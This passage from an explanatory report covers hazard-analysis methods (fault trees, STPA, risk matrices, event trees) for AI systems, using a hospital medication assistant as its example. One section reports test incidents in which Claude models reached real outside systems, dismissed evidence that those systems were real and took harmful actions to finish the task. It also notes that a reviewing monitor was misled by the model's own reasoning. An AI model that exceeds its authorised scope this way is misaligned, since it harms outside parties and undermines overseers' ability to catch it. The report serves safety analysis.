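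Even without percentages, analysts can reduce the tree to minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the top event. The hospital's tree has three, each combining one source of error with the pharmacist's failure to catch it, so every route to the patient depends on the same safeguard. With percentages, cut sets also show where improvements would help most. In Jahanian's worked example of an industrial safety system, one of the seven cut sets, the failure of both valves, accounts for about 95% of the chance that the system fails.

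The answer of 0.05% is correct only if the pharmacist misses 10% of every kind of wrong dose. The general rule for an AND gate is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Here A is a wrong dose in the draft and B is the pharmacist missing it. The hospital therefore needs the miss rate for the errors this assistant makes. If it measured the 10% on handwritten lists, where mistakes often looked odd, that rate may be far too low for an assistant whose mistakes look plausible. If pharmacists miss 40% of the assistant's wrong doses, 0.2% of lists reach patients with a wrong dose, four times the original estimate.

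The miss rate can also differ between branches of the tree. If the pharmacist checks drafts against the hospital record, an outdated dose in that record will match the draft, so the pharmacist will almost always miss it. Even if the miss rate for the other errors stays at 10%, the total becomes 0.04% + 0.1% = 0.14%. The team should therefore give each source of error its own miss rate and test those rates by planting realistic errors in practice drafts.

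A small trial suggests that AI can change how often pharmacists miss a wrong drug. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 pharmacists to compare photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images. Without AI, they missed 18.8% of the bottles that contained the wrong drug. Half of the pharmacists also worked with an AI that didn't show how confident it was in its verdict. This half missed 8.2% of the wrong drugs when the AI correctly rejected them, but 23.3% when it mistakenly approved them.

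The 23.3% is based on only 30 decisions, seven of them misses, because each of the 15 pharmacists saw two such bottles. Comparing pictures of pills is also simpler than checking a medication list. An earlier experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), had a similar result, with participants missing prescribing errors that the software hadn't flagged. The evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that the miss rate is constant, but not to choose a rate for the hospital.

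Adding a second AI to check the first creates a similar problem. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they advise against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently. If the hospital had a second copy of the model review each draft and assumed it would miss 10% of the errors, the fault tree would show a tenfold improvement. But if the copy confuses the same two drug names, it might catch almost none of the errors that result.

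### Random and systematic failure

Khlaaf argues that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI because they belong to hardware safety, which deals with random failures. For example, past failures of identical disks give a useful failure rate, even though nobody can predict which disk will fail next. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause, such as two parts of a program changing the same variable at once, and removing it requires changing something such as the design. In Khlaaf's view, measuring random failures doesn't reveal these design problems, and concentrating on parts misses harms that emerge from the whole system.

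*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) extends the criticism to HAZOP. Leveson argues that software usually contributes to accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. Leveson developed STPA, a competing method, and so has an interest in the comparison, but accepts that engineers still have to deal with failed components and deviations.

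The objection is more damaging to the calculations than to the search for causes. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) confirms that the lowest events in a fault tree represent random events. A systematic failure can still have a frequency, but that frequency depends on the circumstances. Suppose the model always misreads one abbreviation, which appears in 0.5% of patients' letters. The hospital could correctly put 0.5% in its fault tree. If a new clinic that uses the abbreviation in every letter then began to supply 5% of the patients, the error rate would rise to about 5.5%, although nobody had changed the software.

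Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads. For Cruise and Zoox, the monthly counts varied about as much as independent random events would, after allowing for mileage and any trend. The variance was about twice the expected amount for Waymo and three times for Pony AI. After allowing for this extra variance, they could no longer distinguish a slight apparent improvement at Waymo from chance. A model of independent random events can therefore describe some AI systems reasonably well, but a team has to check that it fits.

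Switching methods wouldn't remove the difficulty with numbers, because Khlaaf's own risk assessment also requires likelihoods. Khlaaf leaves how to estimate them to future research.

Analysts can search for causes without numbers. A HAZOP team can ask what would happen if a dose were too high without knowing how often that occurs. Analysts can also list failures without scoring them, and find a fault tree's cut sets without probabilities. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes HAZOP and FMEA in its collection of risk management strategies that don't depend on probabilities. The computer vision study supports this point, because guide words helped experts find systematic weaknesses in the algorithms.

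Khlaaf's point about whole systems is harder to answer. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong, although no component appears to have failed on its own. An FMEA of the separate components could easily miss this error. Applying FMEA to the steps in the work is more likely to catch it, as Nair and colleagues' findings about skipped checks suggest, but only if the team asks what each person assumes the others have done.

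The older methods suit the equipment and data connections around a model much better than the model itself. The guide words "no", "part of" and "late" apply directly to a patient record being sent to the assistant. Failure rates are also meaningful for hardware components, and Khlaaf accepts FMEA for them as long as it is part of a wider assessment.

Suppose a hardware alarm warns staff when the records connection fails, but the alarm itself can break without anyone noticing. Jahanian gives a formula for the proportion of time that such a device is out of order, which applies when repairs are quick:

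q = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ)

Here λ is the failure rate and τ is the time between tests. If the alarm breaks once every five years on average and staff test it once a year, λτ is 0.2 and the alarm is out of order about 9% of the time. Testing it every month would reduce that to about 0.8%.

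## Hazard analysis by control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that covers accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system, then looks for unsafe commands and for missing or misleading feedback that could lead a person or software to give them. Leveson, who developed STPA, says the aviation, defence and car industries use it widely.

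### Accidents in which nothing breaks

One of Leveson's examples is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. A protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could reduce it, and the reactor exploded even though all the protection devices had worked as designed.

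The operators' actions also made sense given what they believed. Earlier tests had shown that the catalyst didn't react with ethylbenzene, but nobody had repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. The operators had no display showing how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat. Investigators who stopped at "operator error" would have missed the outdated tests and the missing display.

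STPA describes such events in terms of feedback loops. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, gives commands ("control actions") to something else. It chooses them according to its understanding of the current situation, which feedback keeps up to date. STPA calls this understanding a "process model", or a "mental model" if the controller is a person. An accident can happen because the model is wrong, because the controller makes a bad decision despite having the right model, or because a command doesn't have its intended effect. In the operators' mental model at Moerdijk, the reactor was warming up slowly and couldn't run out of control.

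### The four steps

An analyst starts with the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. The first loss on the hospital's list is that a patient dies or is injured. One hazard that could lead to this loss is that a finished medicine list includes a drug the patient must not take. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that analysts can turn a hazard into a safety constraint by inverting it. Here the constraint is that no finished list may include such a drug. This is too general for an engineer to implement, so in the remaining steps the analyst works out what it requires of each person and component.

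The second step is to map the control structure, usually as a diagram with the greatest authority at the top. For the hospital assistant, a simple version fits in a table:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set staffing levels and time targets | Lists approved per hour; incident reports |
| Supplier | Replaces or adjusts the model | Error reports from the hospital |
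| Screen software | Opens a draft for approval | A signal that the patient's medicines and letters have loaded |
| Assistant | Adds a medicine to the draft or leaves it off | The patient's medicines and letters |
| Pharmacist | Approves, corrects or rejects the draft | The draft, the letters and a box showing the patient's allergies |
| Nurse | Gives the list to the patient | The pharmacist's approval |

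The map already reveals a weakness. Managers find out how many lists the pharmacists approve, but not how carefully they check them.

It also includes the team's proposed safeguard for the missing blood thinner, which blocks drafts until the full record has loaded. Suppose the engineers took "full record" to mean the medicines and letters that the assistant reads. Allergies are stored in a separate, slower system, and only the pharmacist sees them.

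In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. It could be missing when somebody needs it, given when it shouldn't be, given too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stopped too soon or continued for too long. Duration doesn't apply to an approval, which happens in an instant, so the last row of this table uses the block on drafts instead:

| Problem with the command | Unsafe control action |
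|---|---|
| Not given | The pharmacist doesn't approve a correct list before the patient leaves, so the patient goes home without one |
| Wrongly given | The pharmacist approves a list that contains another patient's medicine |
| Mistimed | The pharmacist approves a list before the allergy record has loaded |
| Wrong duration | The software lifts the block while some of the letters are still loading |

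*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains that a full description of an unsafe control action names the controller, the command, the type of problem, the context and the hazard. For the mistimed approval, the description would read: "The pharmacist approves a list too early, before the allergy record has loaded, so the finished list may contain a medicine that the patient must not take." The context is essential because approving a list is usually the right thing to do.

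The fourth step is to find scenarios that could cause the unsafe control action. Suppose a patient reacts badly to penicillin during a hospital stay, and the ward records the allergy. The family doctor's letter still lists penicillin tablets, so the assistant puts them on the draft. The allergy box on the pharmacist's screen is empty both when a patient has no allergies and when the allergy record is loading. The pharmacist sees the empty box while the record is still loading, concludes that the patient has no allergies, and approves the list.

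The analyst looks for other ways in which the same early approval could happen:

- The connection to the allergy system fails, and the box stays empty indefinitely.
- The box still shows "no known allergies" from the previous patient.
- The pharmacist knows that allergies load late, but has a target of two minutes per list and doesn't wait.

### A requirement for the screen

The team can write two requirements from these causes: "The screen must not accept an approval until the allergy system has returned an answer for this patient. It must display 'no known allergies', 'still loading' and 'unavailable' differently." The first prevents early approval even if the pharmacist is in a hurry, and the second lets the pharmacist see why the button doesn't work.

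The new safeguard is itself a command, so the team has to ask the same four questions about it. If the allergy system fails for an afternoon, the screen will block every approval and patients will stay in hospital longer than they need to, which is another loss on the hospital's list. The team could let the pharmacist ask the patient and check the ward's notes, then record the answer and continue. The team also needs a way to warn staff if somebody records an allergy after the list's approval.

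No test of the model would have found this hazard, because the assistant never receives the allergy record and a draft that includes penicillin correctly reflects the letter. A model that scored 100% would leave the patient in the same danger, and a faster one could even create the hazard. If the allergies take 12 seconds to load and the old model takes 20 seconds to produce a draft, the pharmacist always sees the allergies first. Replacing it with a model that takes five seconds would let the pharmacist approve a draft up to seven seconds before the allergies appear.

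The hospital could find the problem by testing the whole procedure with the allergy system slowed down, but only if someone thought of that test. A HAZOP team could also find it by applying the guide word "late" to the allergy record, if its study included the allergy system. STPA makes the problem harder to overlook because it requires the analyst to ask what the pharmacist knows at the moment of approval.

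### Rismani and colleagues' case studies

STPA can also cover the development of an AI system, where the commands include decisions about data, tests and release dates. Rismani and colleagues tried it on three kinds of system. One was being developed in the Netherlands to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, and another in Canada to adjust insulin doses automatically. The third was image generators that artists use to plan videos. The researchers drew nine control structures, covering three parts of the development or use of each.

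For the sepsis system, they found that the people preparing the data might choose clinical variables that already reflected a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on such data could do well in tests but raise the alarm only after a doctor was worried, which would defeat its purpose. For the image generators, they found that model developers often had no feedback loop with the people who created their datasets. They also found that a safety analyst might have too little time to review a dataset before a product's launch.

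The control structure can also change with hospital policy. The sepsis warning is feedback that helps doctors decide if they may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning system partly controls the doctors. An analysis of the model alone would not show this difference.

The case studies are good evidence that people can apply STPA to very different AI systems, but not that it finds more hazards than other methods, because the researchers did not compare them. Rismani carried out the analyses, and the co-authors and subject experts reviewed them. Rismani had less information about the sepsis system, relying mainly on a published paper and a preliminary meeting with the developers, while the image generator study included eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

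Rismani and colleagues turned their experience into PHASE, a guideline for people with no training in system safety. Four graduate students tested an early draft, a trial too small to show that a busy product team could use it well. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs expertise and time, and that analysts' values affect the results. They also note that a map of commands and feedback can't easily represent people who make decisions together. A poor analysis could give outsiders false assurance.

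Earlier research on AI practitioners suggests that they need such a method but may struggle to use it. Rismani and colleagues summarize this research as showing that different people in the same company often identify and deal with harms separately, and that practitioners are frustrated by the lack of a systematic way to connect harms with ways to reduce them. Many companies also give practitioners too few incentives, staff and funds to use existing frameworks for responsible AI. Rismani and colleagues expect the same shortages to limit the use of STPA.

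### Comparisons with older methods

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA. They divided 21 students into three equal groups. Each group used all three methods and applied each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours for each analysis. Each group then agreed on a list of software safety requirements.

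| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The three figures for the first measure, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", add up to 100%, so they show each method's share of the reported requirements, not the proportion of necessary requirements it found. STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer, so it produced only about 10% more per minute.

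The results also come from only nine group reports, and a method that finds more requirements doesn't necessarily find more important ones. The classification of requirement types drew partly on Leveson's own list of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also published a paper on STPA with Leveson that year. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

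Another study, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), applied both methods to a collision avoidance system for cars and found similar results, with no clear advantage for either.

Leveson considers a study of a fertiliser plant the best comparison between STPA and HAZOP. An experienced HAZOP team analysed the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it went into operation and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team, which was not told about the fire, then analysed the system using only information available before the plant opened. The STPA team identified the causes of the fire and the corrective actions, which the HAZOP team had missed, even though it had less than half as many people and less than half the time.

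This is impressive, but the choice of plant favours STPA. The HAZOP team was already known to have missed the accident used in the comparison, so HAZOP could not have done better. A fairer test would apply both methods to many systems before anybody knew which accidents would happen, then count the accidents each one missed. Leveson accepts that there have been very few scientific comparisons, and argues that many published ones put STPA at a disadvantage because they use simple systems and compare HAZOP experts with STPA beginners.

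These studies support using STPA for hazards that involve software and people's beliefs, but they don't show how much more it would find in an AI system.

### STPA for AI agents

An AI agent can issue its own commands through tools such as email or a calendar, which makes it a controller in STPA's sense. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a calendar agent whose developers move from losses to requirements in a sequence similar to STPA's. To avoid breaches of privacy and failures to tell people about changes, they require the agent to withhold unrelated private information and to notify everyone attending an event after changing it.

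They then turn these requirements into rules about where information may go and the order in which the agent may use its tools. Ordinary software can check that the agent follows these rules as it works. For example, if the hospital assistant became an agent that could send lists to pharmacies, software could block each message until a pharmacist approved it. According to the survey, developers still need better ways to set and revise such requirements and to make sure they cover everyone affected.

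*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also apply STPA to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to the most advanced models. One constraint in the 2026 paper is that safeguards and oversight must always be adequate for a model's actual capabilities and autonomy.

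That constraint is hard to enforce because the people responsible need reliable feedback about what the model can do. The hospital faces a smaller version of this problem when its supplier replaces the model, because the pharmacist's check may not catch the new model's errors.

STPA is less helpful for explaining why a model gives an unsafe command. In ordinary software, an analyst can look for the rule that produced a command. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that analysts have to reinterpret STPA's steps for systems that learn by trial and error, because the behaviour of these systems comes from a trained neural network. Rismani and colleagues add that developers choose a model's data and architecture but don't directly control what it learns. The hospital's team can list "the assistant leaves out a medicine" as an unsafe control action but may be unable to trace the cause inside the model. The team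 would still need accuracy tests, and safeguards that work whatever the cause is.

### The Claude test incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, involving seven test runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. In each run, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the partner company that built the tests knew about the connection.

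For an STPA, the loss would be damage to an outside organisation or its data, and the hazard would be that a model under test can act on systems outside the exercise. An analyst would have had questions about at least four commands:

| Command | Why it was unsafe | What an analyst would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Staff start a run | The environment was still connected to the internet | What shows staff, before each run, that the environment is sealed? |
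| The prompt tells the model what it may do | It didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise | What will the model do if the statement about internet access is false? |
| The model acts on a system | The system belonged to an outside organisation | How can the model tell whether a system is part of the exercise, and what should it do if it is unsure? |
| Staff or software stop a run | Nobody stopped the runs when they reached outside systems | Who would notice, and how quickly? |

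Staff received feedback long after the runs ended. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, but Anthropic discovered the first three incidents only when it reviewed old records in July 2026. It found the fourth in August, seven months after the incident.

At first the false statement in the prompt seemed to explain most of the models' behaviour. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as intended. In September it revised this view, concluding that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete their task.

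The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of it with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Correcting the prompt might therefore not have been enough. An STPA can cover this possibility, because its scenarios include a controller that receives correct feedback and still makes a bad decision.

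The incidents also revealed a weakness in a monitor that Anthropic uses to review records after a run. When Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It could read the model's written reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. An analyst who had mapped the monitor's feedback could have asked what would happen if the model's account of the situation was wrong.

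Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules for testers address all four commands. Testers must verify the isolation before every evaluation and state what is in and out of scope. They must write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. They must monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of scope.

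Choosing the right four rows is much easier after the incidents than before them. A full analysis would have contained many other questions, and the team might have considered an open connection too unlikely to investigate. The question about isolation is also so basic that a checklist could have included it. The models' biased reasoning would have been harder to foresee, because Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. STPA would probably have led the team to ask the right questions about the connection and the monitoring, but it could have prevented the incidents only if somebody had checked the answers.

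### Language models as analysts

STPA involves many similar questions, so a language model might be able to do some of the work. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) describes an early experiment with a simple water heater. The researchers chose STPA partly because its standard phrases, such as "not provided" and "stopped too soon", are easy to turn into prompts. Two experienced analysts rated each of the model's answers as useful and correct, incorrect, or not useful.

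Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT on an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that it might be too unreliable to use without human involvement, but could outperform human experts if people designed the collaboration carefully. Prompts written specifically for STPA produced more relevant results, although ChatGPT's answers tended to be less comprehensive. Models have improved a lot since then, so this is weak evidence of what current models can do.

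In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe their free software, which uses language models for several STPA tasks. They tested it on real analyses by engineers and researchers and report high accuracy. The software could save a team a lot of time, particularly in tracking which requirement prevents which hazard. But a comparison with existing analyses can't show whether a model would find hazards the engineers missed.

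Even a very capable model can only analyse the system described to it. If the hospital's description says the screen "shows the patient's allergies", a model might suggest that the allergies could load late. But it couldn't work out from those words that the box looks the same while loading as when the patient has no allergies. To find that out, somebody would have to watch a pharmacist use the screen or give the model access to the software.

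Software used for hazard analysis can also contain hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool. The controllers it maps include the language model, the software that checks and compares the model's answers, and the engineer on call. The analysis led to 29 principles for the tool, each enforced at a specific point in the code. A hospital using such a tool should pay particular attention to the human reviewer. If the model suggests 80 unsafe control actions and a tired engineer approves them all without reading them, the hospital has the same problem it was trying to prevent in the dispensary.

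### Cost and missing likelihoods

Leveson's main argument for STPA is that technology has changed more than the methods for analysing it. For example, people now spend more time supervising automation than operating equipment directly. Most older methods also need a fairly detailed design. *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles* (Rising and Leveson, 2018) cites an estimate that engineers make 70% to 80% of safety-related design decisions while still developing the concept. A hospital could use STPA before it bought an assistant and put the requirement for the allergy screen in the contract, because changing the screen afterwards might cost far more.

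The analysis can take a lot of time. If the hospital's map contained 20 commands, the team would have 80 combinations to consider before it wrote any scenarios. At 15 minutes each, that step alone would take a team of four 80 person-hours. Leveson reports that STPA cost less than other standard methods in comparisons from other industries, especially once people had training and experience, but also calls for proper cost comparisons with HAZOP. The fertiliser plant study supports the claim that experts can work quickly, while Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's students took longer with STPA than with the other methods. A hospital new to STPA should expect its experience to be closer to the students'. It could start with the few commands that can lead to a patient receiving a wrong list.

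STPA does not estimate how likely hazards are. *RL-STPA* describes it as a worst-case method, and Leveson judges risk by how well safeguards enforce the safety constraints rather than by the probability of failure. Rising and Leveson argue that nobody can know the likelihood of a hazard in a system that depends heavily on software. They warn that analysts on real projects have often wrongly dismissed hazards early because the hazards seemed extremely unlikely.

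This is a good reason not to discard a hazard because of a guess, but it doesn't help the hospital decide what to do first. Suppose the analysis produces 60 requirements and the hospital can afford ten this year. The team can rank them by the severity of the losses they prevent, but many may prevent a patient's death. Without information about frequency, the team might spend its money preventing an event that happens once a century and do nothing about one that happens every month.

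Rising and Leveson's claim is also too strong for a system that is already in use. Once STPA has identified early approval as dangerous, the hospital can search its logs for cases of it. If pharmacists approve 4% of the 200 daily lists before the allergies load, that is eight lists a day. If one in 400 of those contains a medicine the patient is allergic to, a dangerous list gets through about once every 50 days. A faster model would make this estimate out of date, so the hospital would have to count again after each change.

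## Rating risks and deciding what to accept

Managers need a way to rank the risks that a hazard analysis finds, and a rule for deciding which ones they can accept.

### The Codex hazard analysis

Codex was an early OpenAI model that wrote computer code from descriptions in ordinary English. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, explain how OpenAI adapted the US military's rating system to it. They began with four losses that the model's output could cause:

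1. **Direct harm:** injury, including psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, denial of important services, or violations of human rights.
2. **Incitement, manipulation or radicalisation:** someone harms themselves or others, or joins an extremist group.
3. **Discriminatory harm:** the output helps to perpetuate systemic harm against a group.
4. **Consequential error:** people or institutions make mistakes that reduce somebody's quality of life.

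They then defined four severity categories. Category 1, "catastrophic", includes death and permanent total disability. Category 2, "critical", includes permanent partial disability and serious errors that affect many people. Category 3, "major", covers injuries or errors that affect a few people, and category 4, "minor", covers those with no long-term effects. The definitions aren't entirely consistent, because category 1 also includes "direct harm", which, read literally, would include minor damage such as a scratched car.

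Likelihood has five levels: frequent (A), probable (B), occasional (C), remote (D) and improbable (E). The severity number and likelihood letter together form the hazard risk index, which determines what happens next:

| Hazard risk index | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | Unacceptable: stop operations and fix the problem immediately |
| 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Undesirable: senior management accepts or rejects the risk |
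| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Acceptable after management review |
| 4C, 4D, 4E | Acceptable without review |

Khlaaf and colleagues give three rated hazards as examples:

| Hazard | Possible effect | First rating | Main safeguards | Rating with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps people build weapons or aerospace systems that only states could build before | Deaths of civilians and soldiers | 1E | Limits on the number of requests and on helper functions | 3E |
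| Codex writes code that encodes bias | An application misgenders people or reinforces stereotypes | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs, better training data | 2C |
| Codex adds more bugs to code that already has some | Insecure software exposes its users' data | 2B | Security analysis tools, further training, documentation | 2C |

For the second and third hazards, lowering the likelihood rating from "probable" to "occasional" changes the decision from stopping operations to letting senior managers choose. However, Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown how far each safeguard lowers the index.

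The change in the first row is harder to understand, because the table lowers the severity but not the likelihood. Limiting requests might make it less likely that somebody builds a weapon with Codex, but it wouldn't make the weapon less deadly. The change doesn't affect the decision, because 1E and 3E both require only a management review.

### A rating that went out of date

OpenAI rated the weapons hazard "improbable" because Codex could write only small, tightly specified pieces of code. The company had tested the model first because nobody yet knew how such models would fail. Codex handled two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It failed every test that involved coordinating several processes at once and did best when the whole solution fitted into one function or module.

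That reason no longer holds for current models. By late 2026, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The Claude models in the Anthropic incidents described earlier broke into real systems.

This leaves the old rating without support, but it doesn't prove that the hazard is now likely, because anyone building a weapon also needs materials, money and somewhere to test it. Raising the likelihood by one level would give 1D, which requires a decision from senior management, and raising it by two would give 1C, at which point OpenAI's own rules would require the company to stop.

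Khlaaf and colleagues warned that the risk could grow as the model advanced, and listed continuous testing of its abilities as the way to verify the safeguards. A rating copied into a summary without that warning would still look valid years later. A safer entry would read: "1E, as long as the model fails our tests of programs with several modules. Review before each new model and at least every six months." Wisakanto and colleagues recommend naming someone to start each reassessment and deciding in advance what will trigger one, such as a major update, a newly discovered exploit or a jump in a measured ability.

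### Faults of risk matrices

A grid that combines severity and likelihood is called a risk matrix. Matrices are quick to use and lead directly to a decision. Khlaaf and colleagues chose one partly because they often had no data for a calculation. Matrices also have several serious faults.

The categories can hide enormous differences. In the Codex matrix, a hazard that could kill one person and one that could kill a million are both in category 1. If both are "remote", they get the same rating of 1D.

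The result also depends on how analysts divide up the hazards. Suppose the hospital rates "a finished list contains a wrong dose" as 1D, which needs a decision from senior management. If it split this entry into separate ones for heart drugs, insulin, painkillers and so on, each might be rare enough for a 1E. Every entry would then be acceptable after an ordinary review, although the patients would be in the same danger.

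A risk code such as 2B doesn't show whether it is based on a thousand tests or a guess. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can conceal uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate money. Huwyler cites evidence that risk matrices give arbitrary and inconsistent results, and recommends estimating financial losses instead.

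### A yearly estimate for the hospital

Analysts can often replace the letters with numbers by using an event tree. Unlike a fault tree, an event tree starts with an initial event and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to a 1975 safety study of US nuclear reactors.

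Suppose the 0.5% error rate in the earlier fault tree came from a test of 1,000 drafts, five of which contained a wrong dose. Pharmacists again miss 10% of wrong doses, and 5% of the missed ones cause serious harm, meaning death or lasting injury. At 200 lists a day, the branch of the tree that leads to harm looks like this:

| Step | Proportion that continues | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant drafts a list | | 73,000 |
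| The draft contains a wrong dose | 0.5% | 365 |
| The pharmacist misses it | 10% | 36.5 |
| The patient suffers serious harm | 5% | 1.8 |

The estimate of 1.8 serious harms a year is imprecise because it is based on only five errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate, estimated at 0.5%, runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, which gives a range of about 0.6 to 4.2 serious harms a year. This range accounts only for chance in the sample of test drafts. It holds only if the other two percentages are exactly right and the test drafts resemble the real ones.

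Even if a hospital found no errors in 1,000 drafts, it couldn't rule out a true error rate of 0.3%, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). That rate would mean about 1.1 serious harms a year. To show with 95% confidence that wrong doses cause at most one serious harm in ten years, the hospital would need to test about 11,000 drafts without finding an error.

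The other percentages are uncertain too. Suppose the pharmacists' miss rate is probably between 5% and 20%, and the share of missed errors that cause serious harm is probably between 2.5% and 10%. Multiplying the three highest values gives about 17 serious harms a year, but all three are unlikely to be that high at once.

Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by having a computer pick a random value for each input, with likelier values picked more often, and calculate the result. The computer repeats this thousands of times and reports how often each result occurs. If each of the hospital's three ranges is a 95% interval and each input follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), 95% of the results fall between about 0.4 and 6.4.

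Like the simple fault tree, this calculation treats the inputs as independent, so the true figure could be higher if long lists contain more wrong doses and are also checked less reliably. A Bayesian network can include such connections because it is a diagram of causes in which each probability depends on the ones before it. Analysts can also update it with new test results or incidents. But Jackson and colleagues note that large networks are difficult to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them.

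Insurers and security specialists often express results in money. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes FAIR, a method that uses Monte Carlo simulation to estimate a company's expected yearly losses from cyberattacks. The estimate makes cyber risk easier to compare with other business risks. For the hospital, however, a financial figure would mostly measure compensation and legal costs, so an injury that never led to a claim would add almost nothing to it.

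### Estimating events that have never happened

Nobody can count past cases of an AI system escaping human control the way the hospital can count wrong doses. Jackson and colleagues explain that traditional probabilistic risk assessment assumes engineers can identify most failures in advance. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor with well-understood parts, but much less so for a language model that people use for almost anything and whose mistakes can look like correct answers.

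Wisakanto and colleagues point out that people find it hard to tell one very small probability from another, and that forecasts of rare events are difficult to check. An assessor who says "one in a million" may have no better reason for it than for "one in ten thousand", which is a hundred times higher.

Extreme severity can also make it useless to calculate risk as probability times severity. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero would then give an infinite risk, so the calculation would treat a one in ten chance and a one in a billion chance as equally bad, and couldn't show whether a safeguard had helped.

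When there are no records, analysts usually ask experts. In a Delphi study, each expert gives an estimate, the group discusses the reasons for its disagreements, and everyone estimates again. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used this method in one of the most detailed attempts so far to put numbers on AI risks. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, each with four factors:

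Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, if 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raised the number of attempts per group to 30 and the success rate to 6%, the expected damage would rise to $36 million. Two changes that look modest on their own would together increase the damage by 80%.

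Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two tests of hacking ability. The AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose significantly further for a future system that could reliably complete every task in both tests. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI didn't consistently help beginners more than experts or the reverse.

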